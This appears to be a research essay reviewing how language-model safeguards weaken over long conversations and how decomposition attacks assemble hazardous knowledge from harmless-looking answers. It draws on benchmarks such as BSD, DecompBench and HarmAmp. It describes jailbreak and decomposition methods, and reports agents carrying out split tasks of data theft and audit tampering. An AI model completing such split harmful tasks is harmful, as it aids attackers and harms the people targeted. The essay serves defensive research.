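- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40 percent with 200,000 tokens of it.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and refused less as the padding grew. The paper is inconsistent about how much less: the abstract puts the final rate at about 10 percent, while the results section describes it as half the original rate.
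- GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most the researchers could use with it.
- DeepSeek V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as it approached the limit of its context.

These changes are hard to interpret as changes in safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80 to 40 percent, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its additional refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but at 200,000 tokens it scored zero even on harmless tasks, so refusing less didn't make it more dangerous at that length.

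Some agents refused only after they had started using their tools, when they might already have gathered information or taken other steps towards the harm. Longer padding increased the share of these delayed refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

The refusal rates above also come from tests with padding placed after the task, which resembles a request with a huge document attached more than a long conversation that ends with a request. The researchers also tried padding before the task, to imitate a context full of past interactions, and the agents' performance declined more slowly. They compared the two positions by task score, not refusal rate.

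Even so, the padding experiment makes length an unlikely explanation for the early fall that Salmani and Lewis measured. Six answers and the messages between them probably total a few thousand tokens. In the experiment, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate began to fall only after about 5,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's began to rise after about 10,000. This compares different models, and a small one like Llama 3.2 3B may be more sensitive to length. But the content of the earlier messages seems more likely to have caused most of the early fall. Length could still contribute to the slower decline over the next ninety messages.

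### Evidence from ordinary use

A model's safeguards can weaken even when nobody is attacking it. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of its models' safety training may degrade in long exchanges. It was writing about people in distress, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI listed long conversations first among the weaknesses to fix, and said it was also researching how to keep behaviour reliable across separate conversations, so that a model could respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another.

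ChatGPT already had other protections at the time. It suggested breaks during very long sessions, and classifiers blocked answers they flagged as violating the model's safety training. OpenAI acknowledged that these classifiers sometimes rated content as less severe than it was and failed to block it. A harmful answer could reach someone in a long conversation only if both the model and the classifier failed.

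OpenAI's statement deserves some weight because the company can see how people use ChatGPT and had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But OpenAI did not say which models were affected or how it found out. The statement also does not establish that the earlier conversation made the model less likely to refuse the same request. The model may instead fail to recognise the danger, because a person's messages can become more ambiguous or move on to other subjects over weeks of conversation.

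Salmani and Lewis cite lawsuits and press reports about people who came to harm after weeks or months of talking to chatbots, but they don't claim that these cases demonstrate the decline they measured. At least one case can't demonstrate it, because the chatbot that reportedly gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders followed fixed rules and did not generate its own text, so it had no safety training that could weaken.

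### How far the results apply to frontier models

Size alone did not make models better at resisting a persistent user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment. Gemma 4 26B, the largest of the three models, had the lowest safe-response rate at depth 101 on both requests, while Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, had the highest rate on the weapons request. This may be partly because each model faced a copy of itself, so a more capable model also faced a more capable attacker. Jindal and colleagues used the same attacker throughout and also found no clear relation between size and safety.

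Frontier models differ from these in size, training and the instructions that accompany them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes tests in which another Claude model plays the user, following a persona, aims and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. A conversation passes only if Fable 5.1 behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran the tests through its developer API without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai. In both cases it turned off the additional safeguards it uses in production.

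| Area | Single messages, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.7% | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

The difference in results between single messages and conversations does not measure context drift, because the conversations use different requests, involve a user who follows a strategy, and count as failed if even one answer is poor. An answer can also be poor without being a failed refusal. In the self-harm conversations, Anthropic's reviewers objected to answers that acknowledged self-harm can bring relief, even though those answers discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support.

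Because 84 percent of conversations contained no inappropriate answer, at least 84 percent of the answers at any given turn must have been appropriate. For self-harm, the minimum is 60 percent. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, between 38 and 61 percent of answers were safe by the sixth turn. The comparison is rough because the subjects, users and judges differ, but it suggests that a frontier model answers safely more often, at least in moderately long conversations. Anthropic doesn't say how many turns its conversations had, so the results can't be extended to a fiftieth answer.

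Deployment also affected the self-harm results. The same model went from 60 to 94 percent when given the claude.ai system prompt, which includes safety instructions. Developers who use the API without comparable instructions may get a considerably less reliable model. The system prompt made no clear difference on election integrity.

Anthropic's reviewers also found behaviour that resembles context drift more closely. In extended conversations, the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", and it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. The reviewers did not find these patterns pervasive, but Anthropic lists them as an area for improvement. Raising concerns sooner might help with the second pattern, and Anthropic reports that another of its models, Sonnet 5, does this more than its predecessors.

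Repeating a request worked well on the small models, but in the election tests, Fable 5.1 generally kept refusing when a user presented the same harmful request in new ways. One user asked several times for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. The model refused each time, but while explaining itself, it described how someone could construct such a list. A judge that checked only for a refusal could have missed this.

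A real attacker can also remove refusals from the history, which Salmani and Lewis's simulated user could not do. Anthropic allowed this in a cybersecurity test, where an automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever an approach failed. With its production safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as its predecessor, Fable 5. In a separate test, the security company Gray Swan used an attacker trained on many strategies to seek answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions. It obtained useful information for two, both dual-use. These tests include the classifiers around the model, so they do not measure how well the model's own refusals lasted.

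OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without those outer safeguards, against attackers that adapted their strategy over several turns. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, even though they were quite different from the attackers OpenAI had used in training. A model succeeded at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This measures how well Astra withstands repeated attacks, but not whether its answers become less safe as a single conversation gets longer.

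## How harmless answers combine into hazardous knowledge

Information aggregation can happen even if a model's refusals never weaken. It works because several facts together may leave only one possibility, even when each fact alone leaves many open.

*Secure Databases* (1979), by Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, gives the example of a hypothetical register of nine political donors. Users can't look up a donor, but they can ask for the total given by everyone in the same industry, party or region, or with the same level of favour from the administration. The sugar industry gave \$120,000 and the north-east gave \$90,000. Two donors belong to both groups, so subtracting one total from the other cancels them out and shows that the sixth donor gave \$30,000 more than the first. Neither total reveals what anyone gave, but someone who already knows that the first donor gave \$60,000 can now work out that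 the sixth gave \$90,000. Someone who knows none of the donations in advance can work out all nine from the full set of 12 totals.

The danger comes from the set of answers and from what the user already knows, rather than from any single total. Withholding one total would not help, because the totals for the three parties add up to the same sum as those for the three industries, so a user could recover the missing figure by subtraction.

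*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in language models. A user who knows how a malicious program fits together can ask for its parts in separate conversations, and each part may be an ordinary function in legitimate software. The danger comes from the structure the user supplies, although the model might supply that too.

Their paper also describes an extreme case in which an answer's safety depends on who asked. Encrypted text is noise to anyone without the key. Suppose a filter must block any output that the user could decode into forbidden text, but the filter's operator doesn't know which keys the user has. Every output has some possible key that would turn it into something forbidden, so a consistent filter has to block everything or nothing. This is a worst case, because real users don't hold arbitrary keys and real models can't apply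 every possible code, but it shows that the text of an answer may not be enough to determine whether it is safe.

### Measuring leakage

In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues propose a measure that takes the asker's knowledge into account. They call it impermissible information leakage:

$$\text{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \times \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability the asker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the probability afterwards. The fraction shows how many times more confident the asker has become. Taking its logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so two successive doublings of confidence count twice as much as one.

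The first factor, $p_{\text{after}}$, is needed because the logarithm alone gives the same value for a rise from 0.1 percent to 0.9 percent as for a rise from 10 percent to 90 percent. Both are ninefold, but only the second leaves the asker with a belief worth acting on. Using natural logarithms, the full formula gives about 0.02 for the small rise and about 1.98 for the large one.

Suppose a forbidden question has four possible answers and the asker considers them equally likely. The model never answers that question directly, but it does answer three harmless ones, and each reply rules out one wrong option.

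| Replies received | Belief in the right option | Leakage since the start | Leakage from the latest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The first reply leaks $\frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{4}{3}$, or about 0.10. All three together leak $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, more than 14 times as much. The third reply leaks $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to someone who has the first two, but it would have leaked only 0.10 if it had come first. Its wording is no more dangerous than that of the others. A filter that scored each reply as if the reader had seen none of the others would record 0.10 three times and miss most of the leakage.

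The figures in the last column add up to 0.99, not 1.39, because each step uses the asker's belief at that point as its weight. Without those weights, the sum is $\ln\frac{4}{3} + \ln\frac{3}{2} + \ln 2 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

When a question has several forbidden answers, such as many working versions of the same malicious program, the general formula adds up the leakage from all of them and ignores permitted answers. An asker who becomes certain of something harmless has learned a lot as measured by mutual information, the usual metric, but nothing the provider wants to withhold.

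### From one answer to many

Even with a good measure, a provider can't test every combination of questions that a user might ask. Glukhov and colleagues therefore look for a limit on each answer that also limits the total. Suppose a defence keeps the expected leakage of any single answer to at most $\varepsilon$. Their composition theorem then bounds the leakage from $k$ answers:

$$\sup_{p \in \Phi,\; q_1,\dots,q_k} I(p;\, y_1,\dots,y_k) \;\le\; k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} I(y_j;\, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1} \mid p).$$

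$I(p; y_1,\dots,y_k)$ is the expected leakage from $k$ exchanges to an asker whose starting belief, or prior, is $p$. Each $y_j$ is a question $q_j$ and its answer. "Sup" means the worst case over all choices of questions and all priors in $\Phi$, the set the provider wants to guard against. In words, the total leakage is at most $k$ times the limit for one answer, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another.

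That second term is zero if the right answer to the forbidden question fully determines the model's replies, or if the replies are independent given that answer. It matters when, for example, one reply contains a message scrambled with a random key and another contains the key. Each reply is useless alone, so $\varepsilon$ could be zero, but together they reveal the whole message.

The theorem assumes that the defence can't take earlier questions into account, because an attacker can ask each one in a new conversation. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) derive a related result, that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the amount of information each reply leaks.

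The example with four options is consistent with the bound, even though three times 0.10 is much less than 1.39, because $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the leakage under the worst-case prior in $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ includes the prior of a person who has already narrowed the options to two, one reply can leak 0.69 to that person. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.69, and the bound for three replies is at least 2.08, which is above 1.39.

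The theorem doesn't require $\Phi$ to include people who already hold part of the answer, but the bound can fail if they are left out, so a provider relying on it has to include them. Suppose $\Phi$ contained only the newcomer, and the defence answered the three harmless questions and returned a blank to everything else. Then $\varepsilon$ could be as low as 0.10, the dependence term would be zero, and the theorem would bound the total at 0.29. The error in the published proof is a step near the end that sums over every possible answer, including permitted ones, while the leakage measure counts only forbidden ones.

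### Answering at random

To show that a defence of this kind is possible, Glukhov and colleagues adapt a 1994 survey method that protects respondents by making their answers partly random. Their version gives the user the model's real reply with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty message. If $L$ is the most that a single undefended reply could leak, the defence sets

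$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\, 1\right).$$

With $L = 0.69$ and $\varepsilon = 0.10$, $t$ is about 0.14, so the model answers roughly one question in seven. If empty messages are worthless to ordinary users, the defence removes about six sevenths of the model's usefulness on the questions where the provider applies it.

Limiting the total leakage requires withholding far more answers. To keep the combined leakage of 100 replies to 0.69, assuming no dependence between them, the provider would have to answer only one question in a hundred. It would also have to stop people from asking more than 100 questions, including through other accounts. Ordinary users who get a blank can ask again, but so can attackers. At $t = 0.14$, someone who repeats a question 20 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting the answer.

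The defence also requires that the substitute replies leak nothing. An empty message sent at random meets this condition, but a more helpful substitute may not. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studied secrets placed in a model's context, such as stored facts about a user. Even when the model correctly refused to reveal a secret, its replies to harmless requests carried some information about it. A provider that replaced the empty messages with general advice would have to show that the advice leaked nothing.

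### The cost to ordinary users

Randomised response is a crude defence, and a cleverer one might waste fewer answers. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a limit that applies to every defence with a per-answer guarantee. They treat ordinary users as people who also want to learn something, and write $U$ for the amount that such a user can learn from one reply. In simplified notation, the result is

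$$U \le \varepsilon + \inf\,(H + R).$$

$H$ is the uncertainty that would remain about the user's own question if someone already knew the answer to the forbidden one. $R$ is how much the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question. "Inf" means the bound uses the forbidden question and prior that make $H + R$ smallest.

The proof splits what the user learns from the reply into two parts. The first is information about the forbidden question, which consists of information about forbidden answers, which the defence limits to $\varepsilon$, and information about permitted ones, which is $R$. The second is what someone who already knew the forbidden answer would still learn about the user's question, which is at most $H$. Adding these three terms gives the bound.

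A system administrator may want to know which of several possible flaws a server has in order to fix it, while an attacker wants to know the same thing in order to break in. Here $H$ is zero, because the administrator needs the forbidden answer itself. Apart from $R$, the administrator can learn no more than the provider is willing to let the attacker learn.

The bound hardly restricts the chess parent in the earlier example of the empty house. Knowing whether a particular family is at home reveals almost nothing about when the last train leaves, so $H$ is large. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". Their inequality supports this for users whose questions overlap heavily with a forbidden one. It doesn't show that other users must lose much utility, although they may well do so under a crude defence.

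The term $R$ also allows for deception, since a reply can make an attacker more confident in a permitted answer that is wrong. Designers of secure databases have used this idea, giving users without clearance a false record in place of a secret one. *Inference and Cover Stories* warns that such a record often has to include true facts to be plausible, because one suspicious entry may lead a user to doubt the rest and look for the truth another way. A chatbot that gave false answers would also mislead the administrator who was trying to fix the server.

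Current models may reveal more than they need to in order to be useful. *SNEAK* (2026) tested whether models could write useful messages without giving away a secret. Messages close to the secret were more useful than generic ones but revealed more. Several models, including DeepSeek V3.2, scored near the maximum for usefulness but leaked a lot. People also scored highly and leaked substantially less. Better judgement could therefore help, but it can't tell apart two users who need the same fact for different purposes.

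### Anonymous records and differential privacy

Privacy researchers had already met this problem in medical and census data. Organisations used to remove names and addresses from records and treat the rest as anonymous. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name, postcode, birth date and gender. Many "anonymous" hospital records included the last three, so anyone could match them to names on the list. Using 1990 census figures, Sweeney estimated that those three details were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, put the figure at 63 percent using the 2000 census.

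One response was to make identifying details vaguer until each person's matched those of at least $k-1$ other people in the table, a property called *k-anonymity*. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008), by Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, shows how two k-anonymous tables, published independently, can together reveal a person's diagnosis. In a hypothetical example, Alice's employer knows her age and postcode, and knows that she has visited two hospitals. Her details match four records in the first hospital's table and six in the second's. Each group contains several diagnoses, but only AIDS appears in both, so the employer can infer that Alice has it.

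*Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that survives such combinations. It adds random noise to published results so that no result depends much on any one person's record. If $D$ and $D'$ are two databases that differ only in one person's record, a method $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

for every set of results $S$. This $\varepsilon$ limits the influence of one record, not leakage in the sense used above. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including Alice's record can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The limits add up, so ten such publications have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. As Ganta and colleagues explain, the guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and each organisation can therefore apply it without tracking what others release.

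Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety will similarly move from checking individual outputs to limiting what the outputs reveal together. Their composition bound draws on *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022), by Nuradha and Goldfeld, which studies a framework related to differential privacy but more flexible. The designer specifies which facts are secret and what attackers might plausibly believe beforehand.

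That flexibility creates the same difficulty as choosing $\Phi$. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) constructs a method that satisfies the guarantee on each run but reveals the secret after three runs on average. Allowing for every possible prior would turn the framework into differential privacy and so restore the simple addition of limits. It would also make the data useless, since the designer would have to guard against beliefs that no realistic attacker holds.

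The example with four options shows why. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure of one wrong option and gives the remaining 1 percent to the right one. A reply that rules out the wrong option leaks $\ln 100$, about 4.6. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.10 with randomised response would then mean answering only about one question in 46, and even fewer if the person were more confident in the wrong option.

The leakage measure is also one of several methods that compare what an attacker believes before and after a release. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) notes that researchers know much less about how releases combine under these methods than under differential privacy. A statistical agency could have to cancel a planned publication because it would be too risky in combination with an earlier one, even though each seemed low-risk alone.

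Differential privacy is hard to apply to hazardous knowledge. It hides what one record contributes while allowing general facts to be released. For example, researchers can report that a drug damages the kidneys without revealing whether Alice took it. But hazardous knowledge is mostly general, because a dangerous method works regardless of whose records are in a database. A provider therefore has no single record whose influence it could limit.

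### What a database owner can list

Research on secure databases is a closer precedent, because it dealt with secrets other than personal details. The problem of inferring secrets from permitted answers goes back at least to 1970, according to *To Learn More*, the guide to further reading in the textbook *Security in Computing*. By the 1990s it was a recognised concern for military databases shared by users with different security clearances.

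In a 1996 technical report for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguish inference from aggregation. *Inference* means working out secret information from data that a user is allowed to see. *Aggregation*, in their narrower sense, means that an organisation considers a collection more secret than any item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Information aggregation in conversations with AI models can involve either problem.

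The report describes a measure of inference, proposed in the 1980s, that resembles the one for language models. It runs from 0, when one item reveals nothing about another, to 1, when one item reveals the other completely. Its inventors acknowledged that the necessary quantities were hard or impossible to determine, and that the measure ignored the work needed to draw the inference. For example, an encrypted message usually determines the original text in principle, but trying every key is hopeless in practice. The measure for language models partly avoids this second problem when researchers apply it to the beliefs of an actual attacker, who may fail to draw a conclusion that the replies support. The same replies could then leak more to a more capable attacker.

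Dobkin and colleagues define a breach as an overlap between the items a user knows and the items the user must not know. A database owner can usually list the forbidden items. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) argue in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* that owners should name the secrets they want to protect and control how much of the related data each user receives.

A model provider can't list every dangerous question, every answer that counts as dangerous, and realistic priors for everyone who might ask. Some hazards depend on discoveries not yet made, or on combinations of known facts that nobody has thought to try. The guarantees that Glukhov and colleagues prove apply only to the forbidden questions the provider has specified, so a defence could satisfy them and still let a user assemble hazardous knowledge that the provider didn't list.

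Database owners also had trouble with their lists of secrets. In another of the report's examples, facts about each army unit are unclassified but the full list of units is classified. An owner who wants to hide the army's fighting strength might restrict data on combat units, but a user might still estimate it from data on communications units. Ashby and colleagues write that no general solution to inference is possible, because a system can't account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. Listing the secrets makes protection possible in some cases, but it doesn't reveal every way a user could infer them.

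A partial list of hazardous questions could still be useful for AI. A provider could write questions about the worst hazards and estimate how much a series of replies helps someone answer each one. Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure in a similar way, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The estimates would cover only the listed questions, but those might include the most important ones.

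Even then, the provider would have less control than a database owner with the only copy of a secret. Much of the information a model can give is also in libraries, on websites and in other companies' models. Providers are more like the two hospitals, since each can follow its own rules and still supply half the answer.

Dobkin and colleagues found conditions under which query restrictions work. If every query returns the sum of 100 records and no two queries share more than one record, a user who knows nothing in advance needs at least 100 queries to learn any single record. Without the limit on overlap, a user who already knows one record can learn another with two queries, by requesting a sum that includes the known record and then the same sum with the unknown record in its place. The database owner can enforce the limit by counting the records two queries share, but an AI provider has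 no comparable way to count how much two explanations in ordinary language overlap.

Some database designers instead kept a history of each user's queries and checked every new query against it. Ashby and colleagues warn that such checks may be too cumbersome to use in practice and catch only limited kinds of inference. The checks also fail when several users each collect a few of the pieces and combine them outside the system.

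## How much help combined answers give

Researchers measure what combined answers add by comparing an attacker's performance alone with its performance after receiving a model's replies. Glukhov and colleagues made an early comparison in 2024, in which a small model tried to answer questions about dangerous biology and chemistry by consulting a larger model behind a filter that blocked messages it classified as unsafe. Mistral 7B gained 0.95 on their leakage measure when it split up the biology questions, and 0.43 when it used PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewriting a single prompt. Splitting also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack instead of 1.15. Results for a second small model, Llama 8B, were in the same direction, and three of the four comparisons were statistically significant.

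The questions came from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions meant as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues kept only those that their filter flagged, but in later tests, frontier models almost never refused WMDP questions. An attacker who can get an answer by asking directly doesn't need to split the question. A stricter test would use questions that the attacker can't answer and that the stronger model refuses when asked directly.

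### Questions that one model fails and another refuses

Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD; June 2025, since revised) supplies such questions. Its designers had GPT-4.1 write 7,500 candidate biology questions in three rounds, using WMDP questions as seeds. They kept a question only if it had a reliable correct answer, safety-trained models consistently refused it, and a weak model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did no better than chance on it. Of the 57 questions that met these criteria, they removed seven that were too similar to others, leaving 50.

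As in the earlier experiment, the weak model splits each question, puts the parts to a strong model and uses the answers to pick an option. The benefit to the attacker, or uplift, is

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{weak model with the strong model's answers}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{weak model alone}).$$

The designers improved on earlier versions of the attack by using more sub-questions and by training the weak model to split questions better. They trained it on 700 examples of how another model, o3-mini, had split harmless exam questions. They also tried Crescendo, a jailbreak that escalates gradually, and limited it and the other jailbreaks to about 12 calls to the strong model. The table shows the share of the 50 questions that the attacker got right.

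| Strong model | Direct question | Gradual escalation | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

The first column shows willingness to answer more than knowledge. The published example questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and a model can score 1.3 percent only by refusing nearly everything. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the direct questions and mostly resisted escalation, yet their answers to the sub-questions let a 7-billion-parameter model get about half the questions right. A developer who had tested these two models only for context drift would have seen reassuring results but learned little about their vulnerability to decomposition. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted neither attack, and its two scores differ by four points, or two questions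 out of 50.

However, the scoring exaggerates the contrast. A jailbreak gets no credit after a refusal, while the weak model in the decomposition attack always picks an option and is sometimes right by luck. If every failed escalation ended in a refusal and the jailbreaker then guessed, the expected score for escalation would be about 35 percent against GPT-5 and 41 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Decomposition would still be clearly ahead against GPT-5, but its lead against Claude would shrink to about five points, or two or three questions.

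The uplift is also smaller than it might appear from the last column, because Qwen got between 28 and 33 percent right when it answered its own sub-questions without a strong model. GPT-5's answers added roughly 20 percentage points. Training Qwen to split questions better did not improve its score when it worked alone, so the training did not simply make it better at biology.

Splitting a question might also improve accuracy simply by making the models spend more time on it. The designers tested this with WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer. Splitting these questions lowered accuracy compared with asking them directly, presumably because information gets lost when one model divides a question and another reassembles the answers. Decomposition therefore helps only when the strong model would refuse the direct question.

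How much the attacker gains depends heavily on the model the attacker already has. In a further test, the designers replaced Qwen 2.5 7B with much larger open-weight models, which anyone can download. Qwen3 235B got 73 percent of the questions right both alone and with GPT-5's answers. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 68 to 78 percent. Llama 3.1 405B gained most, from 34 to 71 percent, but its low score alone was partly due to refusals, which an attacker can remove from an open-weight model with a little extra training. This test used a simpler version of the attack, with six sub-questions, so a better version might have added more.

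Newer models have since replaced all three strong models in the table, so the percentages are no guide to current products. They do show that a model can resist one mechanism without resisting the other. The benchmark also has a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, where the uplift was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions to begin with. The designers also used BSD to test detectors and found decomposition harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks.

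### When models refuse the parts

Models still refuse many of the sub-questions after a task has been split, and some sub-questions deserve refusal on their own. For example, one of BSD's published cybersecurity questions asks how to make a file with a hidden payload look like an ordinary document. BSD's results may therefore partly reflect ordinary failures to refuse.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these refusals across eight models. A separate model with its refusals removed split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions. Each tested model received every question in a new session, and the first model then combined the answers. The eight models answered about 90 percent of the questions without any refusal.

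GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8 percent of the questions but partly refused 19.2 percent, the highest rate of partial refusal in the group. In its partial refusals, it recognised a risk and held something back but still gave information that the combining model could use. When four judge models compared the combined answers for practical help, GPT-5.2's remained competitive with those of the other models. DeepSeek's model fully refused 11.1 percent, and its combined answers did comparatively badly. A full refusal leaves a gap in the final answer, which a partial refusal may provide enough information to fill. This is awkward for developers who train models to give safe partial answers instead of refusing, since a general answer that is harmless to one reader may give another the information they lacked.

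Liao and colleagues also found that larger models could be more dangerous in this role. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the judges more often preferred the combined answers from the larger model. The judges compared how useful the answers looked, so their preferences do not show that either answer would have worked.

They offer a theorem to explain the pattern. Let $R$ be the probability that the combined answers from a model produce something forbidden, and $R^*$ the same probability if the answers came from an ideal model that reproduced its training data's distribution perfectly. If there are $k$ questions of the same kind,

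$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{k\Delta/2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the ideal model's. Larger models usually have lower excess loss, so their risk has to lie closer to $R^*$. If the training data already contain the scattered pieces of a dangerous method, $R^*$ may be high.

The bound is probably too loose to be informative about real conversations. Excess loss accumulates over every token of an answer. A model with an excess of 0.01 per token has $\Delta = 5$ for a 500-token answer, and with five questions the right-hand side is about 3.5. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem then permits any value of $R$. Liao and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not prove that risk must rise with model size. The comparisons between models are better evidence that risk rises with size.

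### Splitting actions among an agent's sessions

An agent can contribute to harm through its actions as well as its explanations. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The researchers designed the tasks from the start to be divisible. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of steps in which later steps need the results of earlier ones. They then filled in the steps with ordinary operations, such as reading a table or sending a message.

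Each agent received every task in two forms. In one, it got the whole task in a single instruction. In the other, GPT-4o had divided the task into subtasks, six on average, and the agent carried them out one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation between subtasks, so only the agent's changes to files and databases remained. This rules out context drift from one subtask to the next.

The agent succeeded only if it met every condition for the harmful outcome, such as the presence of a particular database entry. Fixed rules checked about three quarters of these conditions, and GPT-4o judged all or part of the rest. A task divided into subtasks counted as refused if the agent refused any of them.

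| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

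GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the newest closed models in the test, refused divided tasks more often than the older ones. But they still refused fewer than one in five, and refusals explain only part of their lower completion rates. Even if they had completed every task they refused, GPT-5.6 Sol would have finished 65 percent of the tasks and Opus 5 57 percent, both less than GPT-5-mini did. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to mistakes in doing the work and, in these two models, particularly to overthinking. If so, a future model could complete more of the tasks just by being more competent.

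Three safety classifiers labelled about 97 percent of DecompBench's subtasks harmless when reading each one on its own, but some subtasks look harmless because the damaging details are in a file rather than in the instruction. An agent that opened the file and considered its contents could object without reconstructing the whole plan. DecompBench therefore includes failures to inspect a single step as well as harm that emerges only from several steps together.

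The benchmark also does not measure uplift in the way that BSD does. To check difficulty, the researchers gave the undivided tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It completed none of them, though it never refused, which shows that the undivided tasks were too hard for a weak model. The researchers did not test it on the subtasks, so it is unknown how many of those it would have completed. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model small enough to run on modest hardware, completed 32 percent of the divided tasks, so an attacker might not need a closed model for those.

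### Help that grows over a conversation

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) studies users who pursue a harmful project over a single conversation. Its benchmark, HarmAmp, has 432 malicious scenarios and 446 benign ones that only sound sensitive. Each malicious scenario had to require more help than a web search provides, lead to something usable such as working code or a plan for a specific target, and have at least three stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied these criteria to scenarios from older benchmarks, rewrote many that fell short, and discarded a quarter of the malicious ones. The researchers then checked the results.

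In nearly two thirds of the malicious scenarios, the model mainly supplies knowledge or skill that the user lacks. In most of the others, it turns information from the user into a profile of a target, and in about 13 percent it scales up an operation, for example by adapting one deceptive message for many recipients. Only the first type mainly involves hazardous knowledge. Someone who already knows how to write a fraudulent message can still benefit from a model that writes hundreds.

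The researchers compared a single request for the whole goal with a conversation in which another model, playing the user, worked through the stages. Across 132 test scenarios, switching from the single request to the conversation raised the share with a harmful answer from 9.8 to 86.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.8 to 42.4 percent for Qwen3 4B, and from 0 to 14.4 percent for GPT-5-mini.

This increase cannot be attributed to either mechanism alone. The model had the earlier turns in its context, which may have weakened its refusals, and several turns also give more opportunities for a bad answer. The measure suits context drift better than information aggregation because the classifier looked for harmful answers, so it could count a conversation as safe when every answer was acceptable but the combination was dangerous. The results may therefore understate information aggregation.

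As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose TrajSafe, a small model that reads the conversation before each answer and can pass the assistant a private instruction. It may tell the assistant to ask what the user wants, leave out certain details, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. Most of the time it should do nothing. The researchers trained it by letting it try several interventions at the same point in simulated conversations and rewarding those that worked out best:

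$$R = (1-\lambda)(1-h) + \lambda s.$$

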